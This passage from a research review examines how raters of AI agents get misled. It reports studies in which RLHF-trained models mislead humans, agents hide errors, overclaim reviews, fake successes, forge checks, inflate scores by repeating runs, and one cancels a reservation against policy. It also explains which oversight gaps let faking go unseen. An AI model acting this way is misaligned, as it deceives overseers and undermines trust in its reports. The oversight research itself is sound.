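In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent has installed the driver for a graphics card, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for general computing. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The log normally records both, but if the agent switches off error messages, the log won't show a failure. The rater minds a hidden failure more than an open one, so it subtracts a further *r*, which is 1 in the figures below.

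If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. Let *h*, the rater's suspicion, be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. To her, such a log is then worth (1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (−5), or 1 − 6*h*. The table assumes the installation succeeds half the time.

| What the agent does | True value | How it looks if suspicion is 50% | How it looks if suspicion is 90% |
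|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal messages | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training favours hiding errors, and the rater overestimates the result by 1.5 points on average. At 90%, it favours the normal installation. The two ways of installing differ only when the installation fails, so training favours hiding as long as the rater scores a silent log above an open failure, which is worth −4. This happens whenever *h* is below 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure would therefore still train the system to conceal failures, because there is some chance that the installation behind a silent log succeeded. The general threshold is 5/(5 + *r*), so it would fall to 50% for a rater who counted hiding as 5 points worse instead of 1.

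Making the rater more suspicious does not always fix the problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after the driver, since trying to install CUDA openly is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater with 90% suspicion thinks the silent log this leaves is worth −4.4, so training favours the open attempt. This is overjustification, because the attempt will probably fail and is favoured only for showing that the agent is hiding nothing. If her suspicion is below 83%, training favours hidden errors instead. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion makes training favour the right choice.

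The second example concerns how much the agent logs. The agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 points to the value of having Python, failure subtracts 1, and each happens half the time. The normal log records only failures. A detailed log records successes too, but the rater dislikes reading it, which takes 1 point off a success. Her trust is the probability she gives to a successful installation, rather than no attempt, when the log has no entry for NumPy.

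| What the agent does | True value | How it looks if trust is 10% | How it looks if trust is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy with the normal log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A rater whose trust is below 30% trains the agent to produce detailed logs that she doesn't want, while a more trusting rater trains it to skip the job, because she assumes that NumPy is installed. A normal installation is the best behaviour, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust, because stopping produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

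Stopping at 90% trust also meets the definition of overjustification, although it shows the rater nothing, so the definition evidently covers more than the name suggests. The rater would slightly underestimate a quiet success, and an agent that never installs NumPy avoids that underestimate by leaving the work undone.

Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on both examples, using a program in place of the rater. In the first example, the agents' behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the second, the formula was right in all but four of the cases they tried.

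If the engineer leaves the failed migration out of his two-page summary, he is hiding a failure, much as an AI system does when it switches off an error message. If he spends a week on slides about a finished project, that is like an AI system producing a detailed log, and his unseen work suffers, as in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model. He probably knows what he is doing, but the AI system can learn such behaviour without wishing to mislead anyone or having any idea what the rater believes, because training reinforces the behaviour that raters pick. Lang and colleagues call inflation deceptive in the weaker sense that it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

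### Would it help to know what the rater believes?

If developers knew B, which describes what raters believe happened given what they saw, they could treat a rating as a judgement of what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues show that even exact knowledge of B may not be enough, because developers can learn from the ratings only the average value of the events that could have produced each observation.

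In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off. Suppose the rater values both kinds of success at 10 and thinks they are equally likely. Her choices then show that the average value is 10, but the average would also be 10 if success were worth 0 with messages on and 20 with messages off. A system trained on the values 0 and 20 would switch the messages off, and no number of further ratings would correct it.

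Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the returns that average to zero under B for each observation and keep each return a sum of fixed rewards for the states the agent passes through. The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity entirely. In the NumPy example, a silent log could mean that the agent stopped or that it had a quiet success. But other logs give the penalty for a failure when Python is missing and the total when NumPy fails after Python. Together these give the value of stopping after Python, and the average for the silent log then gives the value of a quiet success. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about B cause only small mistakes about what the rater wants.

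They tested both methods in four cases.

| Case | Best behaviour | Standard RLHF | RLHF that takes B into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Install openly | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Stop | Install openly | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust | Normal log | Stop | Normal log |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust | Normal log | Detailed log | Normal log |

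Modelling B led to the best behaviour in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because of the ambiguity about successful installations. The second case was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. The result shows that the method can work, but three out of four is not a success rate to expect elsewhere, especially since the experimenters wrote B themselves and knew it exactly.

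Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe raters' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, because real raters do not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. In an early RLHF experiment they recount, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the developers had known what these people believed, they could have credited the good rating to grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it. Their model also covers raters who have the whole record but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is too hard for them.

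Their method recovers what raters want if the belief model is "complete". The model is complete when raters' beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features. A halo effect can prevent this. Suppose raters always assume that a clear report means equally reliable code. They then believe clarity and reliability are equal in everything they see, so a rater who values clarity at 3 and reliability at 7 gives the same ratings as one who values them at 7 and 3. Even developers who fully understood this halo couldn't tell how much either rater cares about reliable code. Standard RLHF would do worse, because it would reward clear reports about code that nobody had checked.

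Developers also don't know which features raters have in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can stand in for the true one if it is complete and can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, whose internal representations may already contain the features people use. They have not tested this proposal.

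*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies the case where the learning system, rather than the rater, lacks information, for example about a user's goals. It divides the error in what the system learns into parts. One part shrinks as people make more comparisons. Another comes from the system's imperfect model of the situation, and more comparisons do not change it, much as extra raters cannot remove an error that all raters share. *RLHS* (2025) takes a different approach by showing raters simulated consequences before they give feedback.

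### Does training on ratings make models more misleading?

The theory predicts that RLHF can raise approval without raising quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of this with human raters who had limited time. One of the two small language models in the study read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

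Raters judged work the models produced before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. On the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
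|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time. They hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the three to five tests raters thought of but failed others.

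Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, so their results are evidence of an effect of training. They also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when wrong, so the effect probably came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The experiment differs from Lang and colleagues' model, though, because its raters could see the complete output but had limited time. Lang and Forré's version describes that situation better. The time-limited raters also did not supply the training signal. The specific reward model imitated the judgments of people who had no time limit, and the programming reward checked only whether a program passed two simple tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on tests of that kind.

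Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but did little better than chance on programs from their own model. Ordinary training may produce misleading work without anything that resembles a plan to deceive, or the detector may have been a poor one.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another before-and-after comparison, using the language model Llama-3-8b. Before RLHF, the model made explicitly positive claims in 20.9% of cases where the truth was unknown and 11.8% of cases where it was negative. After RLHF, it did so in 84.5% and 67.9% of those cases. The increase in outright claims was especially large where the model's measured belief in them was low, so a loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. This comparison also shows an effect of training on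 feedback, but not how much of that effect came from raters' missing information.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of models in the line of OpenAI's o3 saved earlier and later in reinforcement learning. The researchers led some copies to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and other copies to believe the reverse. The later version's honesty depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke promises in only 9% of cases. A second test, in which it had to report false numbers to succeed, showed the same pattern. These results show that beliefs about grading affect honesty, and more reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened the effect. The experiment didn't vary how much a human rater could see.

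Training on ratings from AI judges can have the same effect as training on human ratings. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recounts two cases from earlier research. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON added notes calling its own answers helpful or perfect, which led its developers to add a principle against judging its own work. Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that predicts the output of software tools, learned to promote itself much as the engineer did, by inserting assurances of success that raised the judge's scores without making its predictions more accurate.

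### How often do agents overstate their work?

Several studies from 2026 show that agents often claim to have done more than they did. These findings fit the theory, but the studies measure finished systems and don't compare different kinds of training, so they can't show that ratings caused the behaviour. Lang and colleagues' model leaves out agents' statements about their own work, although one could include them by treating a report as part of what happened.

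*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of overclaiming. The researchers asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a company's billing software, and to explain how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers then compared each agent's final response with its trajectory, the record of what it did. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent, and they didn't need to judge intent.

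Agents failed to cover at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

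Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of the claims they examined that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, 10.3% of the users' reports involved agents misreporting their own actions, a figure that includes only what users noticed.

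*CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that write code to control a robot and then state whether the task succeeded. In three set-ups, the agents claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. They claimed failure in at most two of the 126 successful attempts across the three. Merely careless agents should sometimes make this second error too, whereas deceptive inflation would produce errors almost entirely of the first kind. But the agents could not see the official verdict, and agents that were honest but too optimistic would make the same errors.

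Agents also seem to fake success most often where nobody is likely to catch it. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated finished runs or forged passing checks most often in open-ended, scientific tasks with no automatic check. The theory would predict this, but such tasks may also be harder, which would give agents more failures to cover up.

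*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case from the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. Neither came close to a recent human invention. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a weak method look better. The records of their work show that both recognised this would inflate the scores, and that Fable 5 was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A reader of its write-up would find only a brief reference to the repeats, and a reader of Sol's would find none. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed.

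Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. Deceptive inflation doesn't require a false statement, and a rater who read only the write-ups would probably have overestimated both projects. We can't tell from this case whether the agents learned this from ratings, from automatic scoring or from the many human papers that present weak results in the same way.

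Some false reports may have a simpler explanation. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents in simulated environments and found that some reported success after making no progress. These agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task. Better ratings would do little to help an agent that can't tell whether it has finished, because it first needs better evidence about its own work.

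## How well do people judge long AI trajectories today?

A person can catch an agent's false report by checking it against the trajectory, but trajectories are long. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed attempts by agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The records averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is roughly 50,000 English words, or a short novel. Three quarters of that text was material returned by the search tools. The median was lower, at 43 messages and 39,400 tokens, because a few very long records raised the average. The longest had 476,600 tokens.

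### What the rater sees and how long it takes

The figures below come from researchers who were building test sets, mostly for AI systems that diagnose agents' failures. Their raters were mainly graduate students, professional annotators or the researchers themselves. Many raters knew from the start that the agent had failed, whereas an ordinary rater often has to find that out.

In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three professional data scientists were shown full trajectories with comments from an AI judge wherever it suspected an error. They marked each comment as correct, as pointing to the right place for the wrong reason, or as a false alarm. This took about 20 minutes for a customer-support trajectory and about 30 for a data-analysis one. The raters didn't have to look for errors that the judge had missed, so their marks show how often its comments were right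 but not how many errors it overlooked.

Other raters work faster or much more slowly. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each record of agents monitoring industrial equipment. Pisupati and colleagues cite earlier research in which people needed about two hours to annotate an agent's attempt at a programming task that an experienced engineer could do in an hour.

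Even raters who have the full record may not read all of it. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trajectory. The trajectories averaged 156 steps and about 182,000 characters. At six characters a word, reading an average one in 35 minutes would require about 870 words a minute, more than three times normal reading speed, so the students must have skimmed. A language model helped them by summarising what the agents did in each part. The researchers told the model not to say what had gone wrong and required the students to support their answers from the original record, but the students could still easily skip a step that was missing from the summary.

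A full record can also lack information the rater needs. Liang and colleagues used only models whose records include their reasoning, because some systems hide it. They also discarded 431 of 1,674 failed attempts, some because the record lacked the decisive evidence and others because no single step caused the failure. Their raters therefore had an easier job than someone who has to rate whatever an agent produces.

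The trajectories people have to judge are also getting longer. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a typical task in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, took about 30 tool calls in the first version and takes more than 300 in the second.

### Whether it failed and where it failed

Hu and colleagues had ten graduate students judge whether agents had completed long office tasks. The students read the instructions, the scoring rules and every action, and looked at the screenshots. For three of the agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the trajectories. The two students agreed on 89% to 99% of these, depending on the agent. Agreement was this high partly because the agents usually failed, and two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. For one agent, chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement. Kappa, a statistic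 that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The students' kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88.

Raters agree much less about where a failure began. Zhang and colleagues' students looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. In 310 pairs of independent judgements, the two students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. With more than a hundred steps to choose from, two people would rarely pick the same one by chance, so kappa would also be roughly 0.4.

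Many pairs of students evidently disagreed about what caused the failure. Of the 185 pairs that chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other. Most of the trajectories came from teams of agents with different roles, and the students agreed on which role was responsible in 66% of pairs. Pairs that agreed on the role chose the same step 59% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs that blamed different roles.

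One of the trajectories shows why the origin is hard to find. The agents had to plan a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale for $1,200. At step 73, the accommodation agent began recording nightly prices as totals for two nights. The place it later recommended cost $317 a night, so two nights there plus $596 of flights came to $1,230 before food. A checking agent approved the budget anyway, and the managing agent later corrected a different sum without noticing the problem. The final itinerary, at step 220, gave no price for the accommodation.

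A rater has to look up the prices and add them to see that the plan exceeds the budget. To find where the error began, she then has to trace one price back through nearly 150 steps, including a check and a correction that both make the budget look sound. The official answer is step 73, but the agent didn't record the price of the place it later recommended until step 74, so a careful rater could defend either step.

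Failed trajectories also contain many mistakes that didn't cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people mark every error in 50 failed trajectories. They found 381, or nearly eight per trajectory. Only one error in each trajectory counted as critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, and 31% remained at the end. A rater can spot a real mistake and still blame the wrong step. To find the cause, she has to work out which errors the agent repaired and, for each of the others, whether the agent would have succeeded without it. A rater who judges only the outcome just has to compare the final result with the requirements.

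Raters agree more on the critical step when trajectories are shorter. Qi and colleagues had three people label each of 486 failed trajectories. Kappa was 0.91 for customer-service trajectories, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for programming trajectories, which averaged 120. The tasks also differed, so length may not fully explain the gap. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports high agreement on labels for 1,184 failed programming attempts by models from 2025, but its raters started from labels drafted by an AI system.

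| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Whether the agent completed the task | Kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Qi and colleagues | The critical step, in records of about 29 steps | Kappa 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues | The critical step, in records of about 120 steps | Kappa 0.67 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The step where the failure began, in records of about 156 steps | 40% exact, or a kappa of roughly 0.4 |
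| Zhao and colleagues | Several labels, starting from an AI draft | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Whether an AI judge's comments were right | Alpha 0.78 |

Alpha is a statistic similar to kappa. Pisupati and colleagues' figure comes from only 15 trajectories. None of these numbers is directly comparable with the correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 between supervisors, who give graded marks.

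A single rater can therefore judge fairly dependably whether a task succeeded if she has the full record and clear requirements. But her opinion about which step to blame in a long record isn't dependable, and a developer who trained an agent on such opinions would often penalise the wrong step. Counting near misses as agreement doesn't help much, since only half of Zhang and colleagues' pairs were within five steps of each other. Outcome ratings also leave out a lot. An agent that skips a security check but meets every stated requirement still passes, as the engineer did.

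### What agreement implies about accuracy

Disagreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. If each failure has one true origin and two raters choose different steps, at most one of them is right. Zhang and colleagues' students disagreed in 59.7% of pairs. Even if every step they agreed on was correct and one of the two was right in every disagreement, the average student was right only about 70% of the time (40.3% + 59.7%/2). The same calculation gives a limit of 95% to 99% for Hu and colleagues' raters when they judged whether the task was completed.

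Agreement between raters sets no lower limit on their accuracy, because two raters can agree on the wrong step. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two experts settled the disagreements, and the team re-examined every trajectory it kept. These checks probably improved the labels, but Zhang and colleagues warn that agreement does not measure the labels' accuracy. In the main round of labelling, 747 of 1,041 trajectories had only one usable judgement, so disagreement could not reveal mistakes in them.

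Practice may help raters agree. In a trial round on 100 trajectories, the same group of students chose the same step in 25% of pairs, compared with 40% later. The later trajectories were different, though, and some of them may have been easier.

### Raters who see only an extract

These agreement figures come from people who could consult the whole trajectory, so they don't measure how well someone would judge from an extract. In Zhang and colleagues' trajectories, the failure began a median of 48 steps before the end, so a rater who saw only the last 48 steps would miss its origin about half the time.

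An extract from the beginning would have the opposite problem, because a rater who saw only the first half of a failed run could see the mistake and have no reason to question it. In half of the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but visible evidence of it typically appeared only around step 16. Among the failures that Hu and colleagues labelled, the error became evident a median of 17 steps after it happened, and in 60% of the cases where it became evident at all, this happened at the last step.

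Automatic scoring gives some idea of how much scores depend on the evidence the judge sees. GPT 5.5's official score on MyPCBench, a set of personal computing tasks, was 45.1%. When Hu and colleagues gave an AI judge the terminal output, tool responses and action logs as well as the screenshots, the score rose to 85.0%. Some of the increase may have come from a change in the scoring rule, since the new score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. But Hu and colleagues point out that leading agents tend to type commands rather than click, and may produce few or no screenshots. A person who rated them from screenshots alone would probably underestimate them too.

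### Do these raters make the same errors as supervisors?

When an AI system drafts the labels, there is an obvious risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure or opinion one has already seen. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for Zhao and colleagues, and two people then independently reviewed each complete trajectory and decided the final labels. For Liang and colleagues, the same model suggested where the error might be and what kind it was, but only one person then checked each case, so there was no second opinion to compare.

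A shared draft can raise agreement without improving accuracy. Suppose two raters working alone would choose the same step 40% of the time, and each would also choose the draft's step 40% of the time. If each independently accepts the draft unchecked in half of cases, both accept it a quarter of the time and agree automatically. In the other three quarters they still agree 40% of the time, so agreement rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 55%. Zhao and colleagues' raters may have checked their drafts much more carefully than this, and their fairly short records alone could explain the high agreement. We can't tell from their kappa how much of the agreement came from the raters' own judgement and how much came from the draft.

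Badave and colleagues gave each reviewer a file that included an AI judge's verdict on whether the agents had hallucinated, meaning they had said or done something the evidence or instructions didn't support. To prevent anchoring, they told the reviewers to ignore the verdict until they had reached their own. Agreement between the reviewers and the judge had a kappa of only 0.46, so the reviewers clearly didn't just copy the verdict. But because every file contained it, we can't tell how much it influenced them.

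Some evidence suggests that raters are also inconsistent over time. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), Ji and Chen used data from 50 people who watched agents learn to play simple video games and scored them continuously from −1 to 1, for five or ten minutes per game. When they plotted short clips of play by visual similarity, neighbouring clips often had very different scores. They think this is because people reward an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to pursue the goal. The pattern was weaker in the bowling game, where the scene changes less.

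The plots fit this explanation, but they don't measure how often raters changed their standards. They also don't show when people gave each score, so careless scoring would look much the same. Clips that look alike may also deserve different scores. To limit the effect of shifting standards, Ji and Chen compared only clips from the same five seconds or so, when a rater's standard has had little time to change, and treated small differences in score as ties. When the feedback was good, reward models trained this way worked better than models trained on the raw scores. That is consistent with shifting standards, though ignoring small differences would also help against random noise.

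Halo is as hard to detect here as in the workplace. In Badave and colleagues' data, reviewers found hallucinations in 94% of the trajectories that, by the test's own scoring, lacked clear, justified reasoning, and in only 9% of the others. Agents that reason unclearly may really make more mistakes, which would be true halo, but reviewers who assume that clear writing means sound work would produce the same pattern. Wen and colleagues' results are also ambiguous, because their model's invented evidence could mislead even someone unimpressed by fluency.

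Recency could affect anyone who reads 150 steps in order and then says what went wrong, because the last steps are freshest in memory and the damage is easiest to see there. Liang and colleagues' instructions guard against this by having raters first trace the wrong answer back through the claims and sources behind it, then read forwards to find the first harmful decision. Raters may not choose a later step that only repeats an earlier mistake. This should help raters who might otherwise stop at the first obvious symptom, but every rater followed the same instructions, so the labels can't be used to measure how much the instructions helped.

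## Which workplace remedies carry over to people who rate AI trajectories?

Some workplace remedies become stronger when the ratee is an AI agent, and others weaker, because agents differ from employees. For example, a developer can restart an agent on the same task as often as the budget allows, while a firm can't repeat the engineer's March migration to see whether another attempt would have gone better.

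### How rating an agent differs from rating an employee

The software around an agent can log every action, and developers can often replay the log. Replay can't undo a sent email, and a website may have changed since the original run. But replay lets researchers produce work whose correct rating is known, which psychologists had only in the laboratory. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and a script that follows its refund procedure perfectly. Changing one step of a perfect run and replaying it produces a run with exactly one known fault, so each faulty run can be paired with a faultless one. A rater who flags both equally often is not detecting the faults.

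Developers can also give the same task to many copies of an agent. If one copy fails and seven succeed, the task was probably not too hard, whereas a manager may never learn whether anybody could have saved a failed migration. Running many copies also makes rare failures more likely to occur, although somebody still has to notice them.

Training adapts an agent to its ratings far more closely than an employee adapts to his boss. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small agents for 150 rounds, with 16 tasks in each round and eight attempts at each task, for a total of 19,200 rated attempts. A manager who appraises six people once a year would need 3,200 years to give as many ratings. An engineer may never notice that his manager skips the second page of his summary, but training on thousands of ratings is likely to shape an agent's behaviour around such a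 habit.

People who rate trajectories also have no relationship with the agent to protect, which should remove some of the reasons for generous ratings. But unlike a manager, they may not know what the user wanted, and a flattering final report can still influence them.

### Seeing more of the work

In workplace experiments, raters who watched more of the work were somewhat more accurate. For someone rating an AI agent, seeing more usually means opening the log. This helps only if the log contains the evidence and the rater looks for it.

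Mohammadi tested both conditions with an AI judge, a language model that rates another system's work. It judged 100 faultless runs and 300 with one planted fault each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply to the customer was identical to the reply in the matching faultless run. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, and flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 faultless runs.

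A person who sees only the reply must do equally badly on such faults, because the replies are identical. A person with the full log may not match the judge's perfect score, especially on logs much longer than these.

The instructions mattered too. When the judge saw every step but had to report only problems with the reply, it flagged the hidden faults more often than their twins by 69 percentage points instead of 100. The judge that checked every step was also poor at checking the reply. It caught an invented promise in nine of the 50 runs where the reply contained one, and eight of those nine promises had the same wording.

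Some evidence comes from human raters. In *Hippo* (2026), two people assessed 200 records of web tasks that an automatic evaluator had accepted as successes, and they agreed on 195. They also confirmed 86 of the 94 cases that an AI judge had flagged as lucky successes. In *iOSWorld* (2026), four people graded 128 attempts by a phone agent against lists of criteria. An AI judge without the full action record passed 188 criteria that the people had failed, while a judge with the full record passed 79.

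*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) explicitly treats AI agents as employees. It cites Scullen and colleagues on how much of a rating reflects the rater, and Holmström and Milgrom on the danger of rewarding only part of a job. Ren and Ahn designed a rating system for SharpInsight, a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that their team operates. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged 107 sessions with real users. To save money, the team at first gave the judges only the beginning and end of long answers. An audit found that the judges had received a median of about 6% of the text of the agent's long reports.

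The judges then assessed 20 of these reports in full. The share they judged free of contradictions fell from 90% on the extracts to 5%, or one report, on the full text. The overall checklist score for the same reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

Raters who see only part of a report are especially likely to miss contradictions, because they need to see both conflicting passages. If the two passages could be anywhere in the report, the chance that a random 6% of the text includes both is only about 0.4%. Partial views can also make work look worse. Only 38% of the long reports judged mostly from extracts were rated as covering every part of the request, compared with 89% of the 20 judged in full, though the two models agreed poorly on that item.

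These results come from one product, and no person checked whether the judges were right about the contradictions. But the report text was the same both times, so the drop is good evidence that the extracts left out something important.

Giving a rater the full record does not always prevent mistakes. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow him to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and an AI judge passed the agent's work. Two human raters confirmed 11 forbidden changes like this in a sample of 120 conversations. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when it had the complete transcript or the policy document.

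Im also tested automatic checks that could stop the agent before it changed anything, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the checks rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out facts such as the order's status. Whoever prepares an extract for a human rater could also leave out facts the rater needs.

### Full readings the agent cannot foresee

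Nobody can read every trajectory in full, but a developer can have people read a random sample. In the workplace, random samples give a fair picture of usual performance. With an agent, they might also reduce faked work, because training responds to the average reward, which includes the penalties for fakes that readers catch.

Suppose an honest failure earns 0 and a faked success earns 10, unless a full reading exposes it, in which case the agent loses *L* points. If people read a share *q* of trajectories and always recognise a fake, faking earns on average

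(1 − *q*) × 10 − *q* × *L*

This is below zero when *q* is greater than 10/(10 + *L*). With a penalty of 90, reading just over 10% of trajectories makes faking worse than failing honestly. If readers recognise only half of the fakes, they have to read just over 20%. Large penalties also increase the harm from false accusations. If readers read 10% of trajectories and mistake one in twenty of the honest successes they read for fakes, the average score for an honest success falls by half a point.

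Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with human readers, so the case for it is an inference from how training works. The arrangement depends on the agent being unable to predict which trajectories people will read. If people read only the long ones, training could teach the agent to be honest in long tasks and to fake success in short ones.

Some developers already audit trajectories during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits for reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task properly). A grader also sets the reward to zero in confirmed cases. If honest failure earns zero as well, *L* is 0 in the formula above, and the agent still gains whenever its faking goes undetected. The share of confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout training, but that figure excludes any the audits missed.

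Reading trajectories at random is a poor way to find rare cheating. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit of 4,352 complete trajectories that confirmed four cases of reward hacking. A random sample of 100 would have had a 91% chance of missing all four, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would have required reading about 2,300. All four came from repeated attempts at one task, so a reader who finds one case should check the other attempts at that task next.

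Targeted searches can cover far more records. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits run every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. The developers searched the logs for known signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also took the three highest-scoring sessions in each training environment and rebuilt the graded work from its edit history to see what that work did. Such searches work best for tricks somebody has already thought of, and reading a few sessions at random would give some chance of finding unfamiliar ones.

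### Several independent raters

In schools, adding a second rater often improved a teacher's rating more than observing a second lesson did, because the two raters' personal views partly cancelled out. The same should happen with trajectories, as long as the raters make different mistakes and don't know each other's verdicts.

People who judge only whether an agent succeeded already agree fairly well. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students rated 931 attempts by phone agents, with two to four raters per attempt. Pairs of raters agreed 88.4% of the time, with a kappa of roughly 0.77. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. Paying for extra raters can therefore be worthwhile when a wrong label would have serious consequences.

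A majority vote is less useful for finding the cause of a failure. Qi and colleagues gave each of 110 failed programming attempts to three trained raters, and in 24 of them no two raters chose the same critical step. The researchers excluded those 24 attempts, which is reasonable for a test set, but a developer who did the same in training would give the agent no guidance on its most confusing failures.

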